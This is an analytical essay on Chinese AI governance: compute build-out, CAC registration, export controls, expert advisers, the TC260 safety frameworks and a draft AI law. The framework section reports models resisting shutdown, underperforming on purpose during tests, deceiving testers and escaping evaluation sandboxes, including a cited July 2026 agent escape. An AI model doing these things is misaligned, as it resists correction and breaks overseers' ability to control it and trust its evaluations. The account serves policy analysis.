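Frontier developers need large data centres, and Chinese officials are good at providing the land and electricity for them. Xinhua's *Inside China's 'unlikely' AI computing hub* (闫, 2026) reported that computing capacity in Inner Mongolia had nearly quadrupled in under two years, to 363,000 petaflops by August 2026. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) credited China's "institutional advantages". But the same article said companies were coming for cheap land, cheap electricity and a cool climate, which would attract them under most political systems.

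Huawei's campus in Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, is a good example of what officials can and can't speed up. Huawei is China's biggest developer of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), workers began clearing land in October 2023 after an official ceremony, and the first building was running by June 2025. Two more followed in May and August 2026.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the data center's computing power. They used satellite photographs to identify the cooling equipment on the roofs and calculated how much heat it could remove, which indicates how much electricity the computers inside can use. They then inferred from Huawei's chip sales which chips were there. They estimated that the data center has about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, which together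 match the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a common unit of comparison. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000.

That makes Horinger one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, which is the largest in the world. Even at the top of the range, it would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

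Huawei's chips are the main problem. One 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's B200 and B300 have two and a half times that of an H100. Huawei also can't make nearly as many chips, partly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. But over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly three times to nine times. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia roughly 200 times Huawei's total computing power in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

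The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that Huawei could increase its production a hundredfold by 2027 and still make less than half of what Nvidia does. The Council uses this to argue for keeping American export controls, but its numbers are consistent with Epoch AI's.

Some of the data centre space built for chips is empty. Epoch AI cites a reported occupancy rate of about 76% for server racks in the Horinger development zone, and the national plan to send work to underused data centres suggests that the problem exists elsewhere too. Some of the empty racks may be in new buildings that operators are still filling, so they are weak evidence of waste. But we would expect empty racks if local officials can put up buildings faster than anyone can supply the chips.

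DeepSeek's history also fits badly with the idea that the centre steers frontier research. In 2024 it was a small, little-known startup connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer, and Singer and Sheehan think its success surprised China's leaders. The state protected the domestic market and had relaxed its rules by then, which may have helped DeepSeek, but Beijing does not seem to have chosen it to catch up with American companies.

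DeepSeek later drew official attention, some of which could slow it down. Authorities in Zhejiang province, where the company is based, reportedly began screening its potential investors and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly gave up their passports because they knew things that might count as state secrets. In the summer of 2025, there were signs that a shortage of advanced chips might delay DeepSeek's next model, R2.

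DeepSeek is now turning to Huawei for chips. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) describes a planned data centre with at least 160,000 of the newer 950DT chips. Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each 950DT has about half the computing power of an H100. If so, DeepSeek's cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger is today and have less than a tenth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

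### Registering and testing models

The CAC can slow deployment more directly by keeping a product off the market until it passes a test. It set up a compulsory register for recommendation algorithms under a March 2022 regulation and later adapted the register for generative AI.

A developer begins with the technical requirements written by the standards committee TC260. These turn the broad duties in the 2023 generative AI rules into things a company can check, though meeting them is still a lot of work. The developer then applies to the register. Specialist CAC teams audit the service, focusing heavily on whether it answers a high enough share of politically sensitive questions acceptably. If the CAC approves the service, it adds it to the register.

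Singer and Sheehan report that the register gained 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, which they take as a sign that the CAC has grown more confident in its ability to control chatbot output. The increase is smaller than the annual totals suggest, because the CAC and its partners only issued the final rules in July 2023. If the first 64 services were all added after that, the monthly rate rose from around 12 to around 20. Approval counts also don't measure how long developers waited or how many gave up.

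The CAC may also have decided that chatbots matter less than it first thought, which would be a reason to approve services faster. A forbidden statement about Taiwan reaches one person in a chatbot conversation but can reach millions on social media.

Pre-release testing probably has little effect on how fast frontier models advance, because a developer can train its next model while CAC staff question the current one. The developer loses some revenue by launching late, and its engineers spend time on political answers instead of research. But the shortage of chips slows developers much more.

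### The crackdown of 2020–2022 and its reversal

The clearest case of China's leaders slowing an industry and then relaxing their control began in 2020. The authorities halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. They fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and opened a cybersecurity investigation into the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. State bodies took seats on the boards of some technology companies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) also wrote rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

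Many provisions in those AI rules were too vague to enforce, such as one requiring companies to "actively transmit positive energy". Others did change products. For example, platforms added an option to turn off personalised recommendations.

The leaders thought China was strong enough to withstand all this. The economy grew by 8.4% in 2021, and Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. According to Singer and Sheehan, many in the party believed that China had largely caught up with the United States in important areas of AI, or even overtaken it. If Beraja and his colleagues are right, police contracts had helped create the lead in facial recognition. The leaders were therefore judging China's position partly by a field that the state had boosted and that turned out not to be the most important one.

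The crackdown severely damaged some industries, most of all for-profit tutoring, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars. The harm to Chinese AI is much harder to estimate. The best-known targets ran payment, shopping and taxi apps, although Alibaba was also an important AI developer. Economic growth fell to 3.1% in 2022, but pandemic lockdowns and a property crisis would have hurt growth anyway.

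China then suffered several setbacks within about three months. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November made it obvious that Chinese developers were behind. In November and December people protested against the lockdowns. The economy stayed weak into 2023, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June, after which the government stopped publishing the figure for a while.

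It's impossible to tell which of these mattered most, but the leaders seem to have responded more to events than to anyone's advice. The chip restrictions show how much perception mattered. In late 2022 they looked like a threat to the survival of Chinese AI. Nobody knew then that their initial effect would be modest, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia would design new ones that complied with the rules.

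The change of direction took time to reach the regulator. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the CAC published a draft of its generative AI rules that was as strict as anything from the crackdown. The draft would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which is practically impossible. The final version in July was softer, and the government put off its plans for a comprehensive AI law.

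By the end of 2024, Chinese AI companies had recovered much of their momentum. The looser rules, the stockpiled chips and the companies' determination to catch up may each have contributed, but the timing doesn't show which of them did.

Singer and Sheehan see a cycle in these events, in which China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it to encourage growth when they feel weak. This is plausible, but it rests on one crackdown and one reversal. It also doesn't clearly predict what the leaders would do in a period like 2025, when they were confident about AI but worried about the economy. That year they promoted AI throughout industry while also requiring labels on AI-generated content and restricting DeepSeek's staff. If the pattern holds, people who want Beijing to slow AI down will have a better chance when its leaders think they are ahead.

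### Controls on what leaves the country

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited exports would include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure.

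EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) lists three of the draft's thresholds for other large models: training that used at least 10²⁶ calculations, at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a place in the world's top ten in certain assessments, which the draft doesn't identify. A ranking is also an unstable basis for a legal duty, because new releases can quickly push a model down the list, as happened to Kimi K3.

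Under the draft, a company would need permission to move a restricted model itself overseas, but foreigners could still use it through an app, a website or a programming interface. Technology that developers have already published as open source would be exempt. Alfredo Montufar-Helu of the consultancy Ankura told Reuters that this approach reflects a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad.

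The ministries gave safety as one reason. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites their concern about systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own, and EconoTimes adds that they want to prevent loss of control. Competition is clearly another reason. In July, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies whether to limit foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), by contrast, presents the revision as routine and not directed at any particular country.

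One part of the draft took effect on 16 October, before public comments closed on 15 November. Companies must now register certain transfers in advance, including sales of technology to foreigners, licences for its use overseas, and deals that give a foreign owner control. The requirement also covers transfers that were already under way.

The controls would mostly affect who can own and run Chinese models, and would leave companies free to train them in China as fast as they can. They might restrict training abroad, however. EconoTimes reports that researchers at major Chinese labs have asked whether the rules cover models trained or run on foreign-owned servers in other countries. Advanced chips are so scarce in China that applying the rules to these models could slow the frontier labs considerably.

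## How experts reach China's leaders, and what their safety advice has changed

Several of China's leading AI experts have warned publicly that advanced AI could escape human control or wipe out humanity, and some of them advise the government. Xi Jinping now also talks about keeping AI under human control. Specialists on China disagree about how much influence the experts have, so it isn't clear whether they persuaded him.

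According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article from September 2025, Chinese academics argue intensely about AI governance, but their discussions "seem to have limited influence on actual policymaking". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is more hopeful, suggesting that a small group of safety-minded experts might be influencing the leadership and preparing the ground for regulation.

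Experts have put a lot of work into three projects that help test these views: a national AI safety body, an official framework of AI risks, and a comprehensive AI law.

### How advice reaches the leadership

The most prestigious route is a lecture at a Politburo study session. The lecturer gets most of a two-hour meeting with the country's top leaders, but has little freedom over what to say. According to an anonymous article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China, party officials choose an expert on a subject the general secretary cares about, then work on the text with the expert until it fits the general secretary's priorities. A professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said preparation took more than three months. Lecturers can have up to three dress rehearsals.

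A lecturer is therefore unlikely to surprise Xi with an argument for slowing AI down. The months of preparation may be a better time to make one, because the officials who help with the text also have to learn the subject.

Only two academics have lectured to the Politburo on AI, Gao Wen in 2018 and Zheng Nanning in 2025. ChinaTalk finds it encouraging that both have taken AI risks seriously. Gao co-wrote a 2021 paper on the security risks of artificial general intelligence, and Zheng has pointed out that people have used technology to "cause disasters for humanity". But Gao's paper came out three years after his lecture, so it can't be why officials picked him. Zheng also works on robotics and industrial automation, which the leadership is keen to promote, and this work explains his invitation at least as well as his views on risk.

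Experts on advisory committees attached to ministries can give more detailed advice and write guidelines themselves, but their influence depends on the ministry. The best-known committee on AI ethics belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which has lost much of its influence over regulation since 2023.

Universities and think tanks also send leaders short confidential reports known as *neican*, or "internal references". A leader who likes one may write an instruction on it, which officials then have to respond to. This could be the most effective route, but outsiders rarely see the reports or the instructions.

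Two other routes are easier to follow. TC260, the CAC's standards committee, invites researchers and companies to help draft its documents. Legal scholars write whole model laws and publish them, hoping official drafters will borrow from them.

### The main advisers

Andrew Yao is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. He leads Tsinghua's College of AI, and his undergraduate programme has trained many people at China's leading AI startups. Singer and colleagues describe him as one of the most outspoken Chinese voices on severe AI risks. He told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species, and that if we do nothing "we are going to be eliminated". Xi sent him a public letter of praise the same year, but it was about his scientific work, so we can't infer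 from it whether Xi shares his fears.

Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, probably has the best connections to the government. He advises the State Council and has lectured to the Politburo three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. He also chaired the science ministry's AI ethics committee. In 2024 he, Yao and others warned in the journal *Science* of "an irreversible loss of human control" over AI systems.

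Zeng Yi, who studies brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sits on a national AI governance committee and directs the Beijing city government's AI safety institute. He has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of human extinction. He also signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American research group that worries about superintelligence.

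Zhou Bowen's access comes through the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the state-backed research centre he directs. He argues that developers should improve safety at the same rate as capability, and pictures this balance as a 45-degree line. His laboratory's staff both build large models and test them for dangerous abilities, so they can offer officials experience that most professors can't.

Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, led the writing of one of the model AI laws and explains government plans to the public in official newspapers. Her proposals tend to address who should bear which legal duties. In May 2025 she and a colleague suggested excusing non-profit open-source models from some rules, such as algorithm registration, if their developers published risk assessments and maintained safeguards.

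These experts all work for institutions that the party supervises. University presidents, for example, are generally party officials, and research priorities follow national ones. Experts in this system can warn about human extinction, as Yao and Zeng have, but advice that conflicts with national priorities is presumably harder to give and easier for leaders to ignore.

### The safety institute that became a network

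CnAISDA, China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, is the clearest success for these experts. Singer and colleagues reconstructed its history from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and party documents.

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park and invited China, despite controversy over including it. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the summit. Some Chinese experts wanted China to have one too, because it would let them represent their country in the international discussion.

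This was a good argument to take to Beijing because a government that wants a say in global rules doesn't like to miss the meetings about them, and sending a delegation doesn't slow down Chinese companies.

At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject. Rival bids followed over the next few months, including new institutions in Beijing and Shanghai and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese AI safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June, and in September he showed the United Nations a slide about a national research network with a slightly different name.

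CnAISDA, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, combined Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, research groups under the industry ministry and others, which let the government avoid choosing between them. Canada, France and India had also built networks out of existing institutions, but CnAISDA focused more on catastrophic risks than the French and Indian networks did.

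CnAISDA gained few powers. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff, and it tests frontier models. When Singer and colleagues wrote about CnAISDA in June 2025, it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own. Its phone number and address were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English. Its English name put safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name. Some of its members test Chinese models, but CnAISDA has no known power to make companies hand them over.

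Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of the network's influence at home, and the results were mixed. IT Home's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reported that the head of a centre under the NDRC spoke at CnAISDA's meeting there, which fits the rumours that the NDRC supports CnAISDA. CnAISDA's members also presented a new version of the safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had signed earlier. The new text added frontier risks and international cooperation. Its sponsors said they would follow up with disclosure and testing, but the commitments are voluntary.

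At the same conference, China proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. Geopolitechs predicted that it would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety abroad. The 2026 version of China's AI safety framework gives this prediction some support, because its principle on international cooperation names the new organisation but not CnAISDA.

American interest in such cooperation had also faded. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025, and by June his administration had removed "safety" from the US institute's name. A Chinese body designed to work with foreign counterparts loses much of its purpose if an important one is no longer interested.

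Chinese experts do sometimes get what they ask for, so the sceptics are wrong if they mean that this never happens. Without the experts' lobbying, China might well have had no equivalent of the foreign institutes. But the experts depended on an opportunity that foreign governments had created, and they got the part of their request that required the least from Beijing.

### Traces of expert advice in Xi's speeches

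Singer and colleagues based much of their hope on Xi's speech to the Politburo in April 2025, two months after CnAISDA's launch. ChinaTalk noticed that Xi recommended early warning of AI risks, which a document CnAISDA handed out in Paris had also recommended. It concluded that the thinking of Yao and Xue was "finding resonance at the very top".

CnAISDA may not be the cause of the similarity, because the idea goes back at least to the ethics guidelines of 2021, probably the ones Xue's own committee wrote for the science ministry. If so, Xue might still deserve some credit, but for that committee work four years earlier. CnAISDA had also been more specific than Xi, asking for warning thresholds for systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans".

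Another phrase may have reached Xi through Xue, but Xi used it differently. Xue was the lead author of a 2024 report that called AI *safety* a global public good, because a country that prevents an AI disaster protects everyone else. In April 2025 Xi said that AI *itself* could be an international public good. He was talking about helping developing countries build and use AI, which in practice would often mean Chinese AI.

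Xi was more direct by July 2026, when he told that year's Shanghai conference that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Xue's committee had used almost the same words in 2021. But Xi had asked for "controllable" AI in 2018, before the committee's guidelines existed, so the experts could have been elaborating on his phrase. Each side seems to have borrowed from the other, and the public record doesn't show who influenced whom.

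MIRI treats Xi's 2026 speech as one of many signs that China wants to coordinate on AI risks. Its memo also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who warned at Davos in 2025 against "reckless competition among countries", and a Chinese ambassador who wanted humans to be able to press a stop button. These officials are senior and didn't have to say such things, but most of the official statements in the memo come from speeches to foreigners or international meetings. They are decent evidence that Beijing would be willing to discuss loss of control, but much weaker evidence that it has accepted sacrifices at home to prevent it.

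### Three versions of the AI safety framework

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the risks of AI and measures to reduce them, is aimed more at people inside the country. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024. The official purpose of *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (TC260, 2024) was to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and build international agreement. But Sheehan and Singer (2025) argue in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the main audience is Chinese ministries, standards bodies and developers. They point out that officials released version 2.0 at a domestic cybersecurity event, a week before a United Nations meeting where they could have presented it.

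The framework also gives experts an unusually direct way to contribute to policy. Version 2.0's acknowledgements list universities, leading research laboratories, Alibaba and Huawei. For version 3.0, Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 brought together research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance.

| Version | Text on loss of control | Other main changes |
|---|---|---|
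| 1.0, September 2024 | Future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control | First official list of risks and remedies |
| 2.0, September 2025 | Intelligence might leap suddenly; new principle of preventing loss of control; emergency "circuit breakers" | Weapons, open-source models, jobs; a system for grading risks |
| 3.0, September 2026 | AI already shows signs of improving itself; some models have resisted shutdown or escaped from tests | AI agents, robots, cyberattacks carried out by AI |

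The first two versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* presented loss of control as a future scenario. Version 3.0 (2026) treats part of that scenario as already under way. Its preface describes a "self-accelerating" trend in which models learn and improve themselves recursively, and calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control.

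Version 3.0 also lists misbehaviour, alongside hallucinations, among the ordinary defects of today's models. To complete a task, a model may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing it, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box gives examples from the industry. Some models disabled the script meant to shut them down, and others deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test. Still others broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

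The last example closely matches a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. About two months later, an American accident had entered an official Chinese list of risks. Experts who follow foreign research probably made that possible, since they could now cite a real incident instead of the scenario they had in 2024. Their role in adding it to the list may be the best evidence that they are useful to officials.

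The new material covers agents more than any other topic. TC260 describes how agents might misuse identities and permissions, misunderstand a goal, use a compromised tool, or act on false memories an attacker has planted. Its nine-page appendix on managing these risks is longer than the other two appendices combined.

The priorities have changed less than the list of risks. Version 3.0 still makes promoting innovation the "first task", although it also gives development and safety equal weight and calls for prompt action on threats to human survival. It asks regulators to be tolerant towards research and to let companies try new technology in controlled "sandboxes". Its safety risks include one that few foreign safety researchers would list, that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software.

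The drafters of version 3.0 took the central sentence of its principle on loss of control from Xi. In July 2026 he called for laws, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and the principle repeats this list almost word for word. The drafters may have chosen the examples and the technical remedies themselves.

### What became a rule

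Version 3.0 of the framework isn't mandatory, but it gives regulators a benchmark for overseeing companies, according to Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Its influence therefore depends on which parts officials turn into standards and regulations.

Sheehan and Singer expected this to happen much faster than it would in the United States, and some evidence supported their expectation. In January 2025, four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October officials had finished some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

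Frontier risks have been harder to get into national standards. In April 2025 the government issued its first three national standards on the security of generative AI. They are formally recommendations, but in practice companies need to follow them to register a chatbot. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, an early preparatory document had mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. The drafters removed this passage from the draft national standard, and the final version also omits it. The 31 risks that companies must test for are things like violating "core socialist values", discrimination and commercial misconduct.

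TC260 published the first framework, which warned about AI competing with humans for control, seven months before those standards became final. The strongest evidence for the sceptics is that officials described loss of control in a document that requires nothing of companies, but left it out of the standards that companies have to work through before launching a product.

Agents may turn out differently. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines that, according to The Straits Times, require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and leave final decisions to the user. Regulators are more likely to act on this kind of failure, such as an agent deleting a company's files, because it affects products already on sale. They can postpone dealing with the risk of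 an AI that seeks power.

China also allows developers to hire outside organisations to assess their models, but it has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

Many of the experts who take loss of control seriously don't want to stop frontier research. 郑 (2026), in *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作*, a commentary published six days after version 3.0, argues that the recent escapes justify assessing the risk carefully but not pausing all research and use. He recommends the framework as a basis for talks with the United States. If most advisers hold views like his, Beijing could follow their advice completely without slowing frontier research much.

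### The law that keeps coming back

A comprehensive AI law would be harder to ignore than a framework. Scholars have been drafting one since 2023, in response to the State Council's inclusion of an AI law in its plan for that year.

A team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, led by Zhou Hui, published the first that August. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) examined it. The proposal's main tool was a "negative list" of risky kinds of AI that nobody could develop or release without a government permit. Developers of foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, would also need a yearly report from an independent body made up mostly of outsiders. Two further articles required human control of AI, including AI that acts on its own. Jason Zhou of Concordia AI saw this as a sign that Chinese and foreign experts were starting to agree about frontier risks.

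Zhang Linghan led another draft, which was friendlier to open-source developers. The State Council kept the law in its plan for 2024, then replaced it in 2025 with a vaguer promise to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI".

Zhang insisted that the AI law had not been abandoned. In an article that Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* translates at length, she noted that Chinese legislators often take an item off their plans and put it back, as they did repeatedly with a regulation protecting children online before adopting it. She thought the government wanted to coordinate an AI law with changes to many other laws. AI Safety in China also expected a broad law to follow narrower, quicker rules.

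They were right that it would return. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法 专家建议* (2026) reported that the State Council's plan, published on 11 May 2026, called for faster work on "comprehensive" AI legislation. On 3 November an NDRC official, Wang Ruomeng, said the same at a press conference. This mostly repeated the May promise, though Caixin treated it as new. Neither the State Council's plan nor Wang set a date for passing the law, and the legislature's own plan made its review of a draft depend on circumstances.

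It's hard to credit scholars with these two changes of schedule, because the pressure for a law hardly changed. Scholars wanted one in 2023, when officials listed it, and many still did in 2025, when officials dropped it. Members of the legislature also asked for it in 2025. Quan Heng, who leads the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, proposed a law that would sort AI uses into four levels of risk. The leadership's turn towards growth better explains the delay, and the spread of AI agents might explain the renewed interest, though no official has confirmed either.

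Scholars also disagree about timing. Zhi Zhenfeng, who works at the same academy as Zhou Hui, told Legal Daily that China should regulate sector by sector and write a unified law once conditions are ripe. Officials can find a respected expert to support either schedule.

The newest proposal, from Zhejiang University, has 99 articles in eight chapters. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) reported its release on 24 September 2026, four months after the State Council had promised faster work, so the proposal can't have prompted that promise. Researchers interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) said it protected users' rights while answering companies' complaints about duplicated paperwork, too many approvals and heavy burdens on small firms.

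A second version followed on 7 November. *浙大发布《人工智能法》建议稿2.0版* (杨, 2026) picks out practical questions about agents. If an AI orders the wrong takeaway, does the customer have to pay? Does someone who asks an AI to transfer money also give it legal authority to act for them? Can an agent enter another company's app just because its user agrees? These questions matter to many people, and a court will soon have to answer them, but they are very different from the 2023 proposal to license dangerous AI before anyone builds it.

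No one can tell whether any of this will affect the wording of the law until the government publishes its own draft. China's privacy law is a discouraging precedent. A government office asked scholars to work on it, and they produced a draft in 2005, but the effort then stalled for years. By the time officials returned to it, technology and the law had changed, and little of the scholars' text survived in the law that took effect in 2021. AI is changing faster, and the Academy of Social Sciences wrote its first draft of an AI law before AI agents were common.

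The permit requirement in that draft could have slowed frontier development in China more directly than any other proposal, because it applied to building a system as well as releasing it. But its effect would have depended on what was on the negative list. The scholars did not specify how officials should draw up the list, so a government that wanted faster progress could have adopted their law and kept the list very short.

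## How the public and companies change Chinese AI rules

Public anger and company lobbying have both changed Chinese AI rules, mostly when officials already wanted to regulate the subject. A magazine article about food-delivery riders helped put a clause into a binding regulation in little more than a year. By contrast, scholars have been drafting a national AI law since 2023, and China still has not passed one.

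### The policy funnel

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes Chinese rule-making as a "policy funnel" with four layers. The top layer is real events, such as a popular new app or a scandal. The second is the beliefs of Xi and the party, which affect whether officials see these events as a problem. In the third, the "world of ideas", academics, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists argue about what to do. At the bottom, party and government bodies write the rule. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers.

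Sheehan started with finished regulations, looked for the earliest appearance of each term and requirement, and talked to people who had advised the drafters. This is a good way to learn where a clause came from, but it can't show how many complaints never made it into a regulation, so it probably makes the system look more responsive than it is.

China's regulation of recommendation algorithms began with the party's own worries. By 2016 the most popular news app in China was ByteDance's Toutiao, which chose stories to suit each reader. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao didn't need an editor-in-chief and shouldn't teach its users values. Within weeks the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that an age of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more. It attacked such apps again on three consecutive days in September 2017.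 In April 2018 the internet regulator, the CAC, made app stores block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised. Binding rules took effect only in March 2022.

By then the regulation also protected workers, a purpose that had little to do with news. About six million people delivered food in China in 2020, and two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98% of the market. Their algorithms set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and rode against the traffic. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation, based partly on years of work by Chinese sociologists, that spread widely online. The companies offered small concessions, such as letting customers agree to wait five more minutes.

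In July 2021 the government went further, when seven agencies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to set delivery times and use a "moderate" one. The regulation on recommendation algorithms then required companies to protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article had prompted this requirement. An engineering manager at one platform told him that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan reported that its system now made four estimates of the delivery time and used the longest. It isn't clear how much these changes helped the riders, who by some accounts still work in gruelling conditions.

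Delivery riders who organised themselves fared much worse. Police often detained strike leaders, and in early 2021 they arrested a prominent labour organiser. The authorities were willing to address public grievances, but not to let people build an organisation that could make other demands.

Face-swapping video got a much faster response. In February 2019 an internet user put one actress's face onto another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and he took it down within two days. In April a legislative committee proposed a ban on using technology to fake a person's likeness, after some ministries had raised the issue. In August a face-swapping app called Zao caused another outcry, and three months later the CAC and two other agencies issued rules on fake video. These early rules were vague, so officials spent the next three years on a fuller regulation.

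Companies had time to influence that regulation. In May 2020 the research institute of Tencent, which owns WeChat as well as film and games businesses, argued in a report that the word "deepfake" unfairly stigmatised a useful technology, and proposed "deep synthesis" instead. The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before the report, and in January 2022 the CAC used it in the title of its draft. Sheehan couldn't establish how the CAC came to adopt it. The report may have backfired on Tencent, because it described many harmless uses of the technology, and the regulation covered those too, including AI-written text.

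The CAC depends on outsiders partly because it knows more about controlling online content than about AI. It may consult over a hundred experts on one regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it. The CAC then circulates the draft among its own bureaus and other ministries before the public sees it, and among the ministries again afterwards. The public therefore comments on a text that officials have already negotiated. Companies can also reach officials outside this process. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence sends officials regular reports on what the industry needs, and individual firms lobby directly.

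### The generative AI measures, draft and final

The 2023 rules for generative AI are the best case for studying the effect of comments, because the draft and final text are both public and only three months apart. The CAC released the draft on 11 April and took comments until 10 May. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

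| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 | Known objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Providers must be able to ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve these qualities | Industry representatives and lawyers doubted that the draft was technically feasible |
| Security assessment | Required for every service offered to the public | Required only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people | Seven scholars proposed this change |
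| Research and internal use | No explicit exemption | Exempt if the mainland public can't use the service | Legal researchers asked who counted as "the public" |
| Banned output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar methods | Correct the problem promptly and report it, with no fixed deadline | Commenters objected to the burden on providers |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set none; suspension or termination of service | Suspension of service; no fines beyond those in other laws | Unclear |

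*Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* (Sun and Zeng, 2023) is the source for most of the objections. Sun and Zeng wrote it after the consultation closed but before the final version appeared, so they couldn't have chosen complaints to fit the result. They relied on public statements by companies and lawyers, which are only an indication of what those groups told the CAC.

Some of the changes matter less than they seem. Sun and Zeng thought the Chinese text of the draft applied only to services for the public, though an English reader could easily think it covered all AI research. If they were right, the research exemption mostly clarified what the CAC already meant. Dropping the fines also did little for large companies, since 100,000 yuan is only about $14,000 and other laws still allowed heavier penalties.

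The change on training data was far more valuable, because no developer could have met the original demand. Small firms would have struggled even more, since many build their services on open-source models whose training data they have never seen. The three-month deadline could also have been expensive, because a company might have had to retrain a model repeatedly as users found new ways to get forbidden answers out of it.

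Ordinary users lost some protection. The draft banned companies from profiling people based on what they typed into a chatbot, but the final version left out the ban. The draft also required providers to prevent any user from relying too heavily on a chatbot or becoming addicted to it, while the final version required this only for minors.

### Comments or a change of mood at the top?

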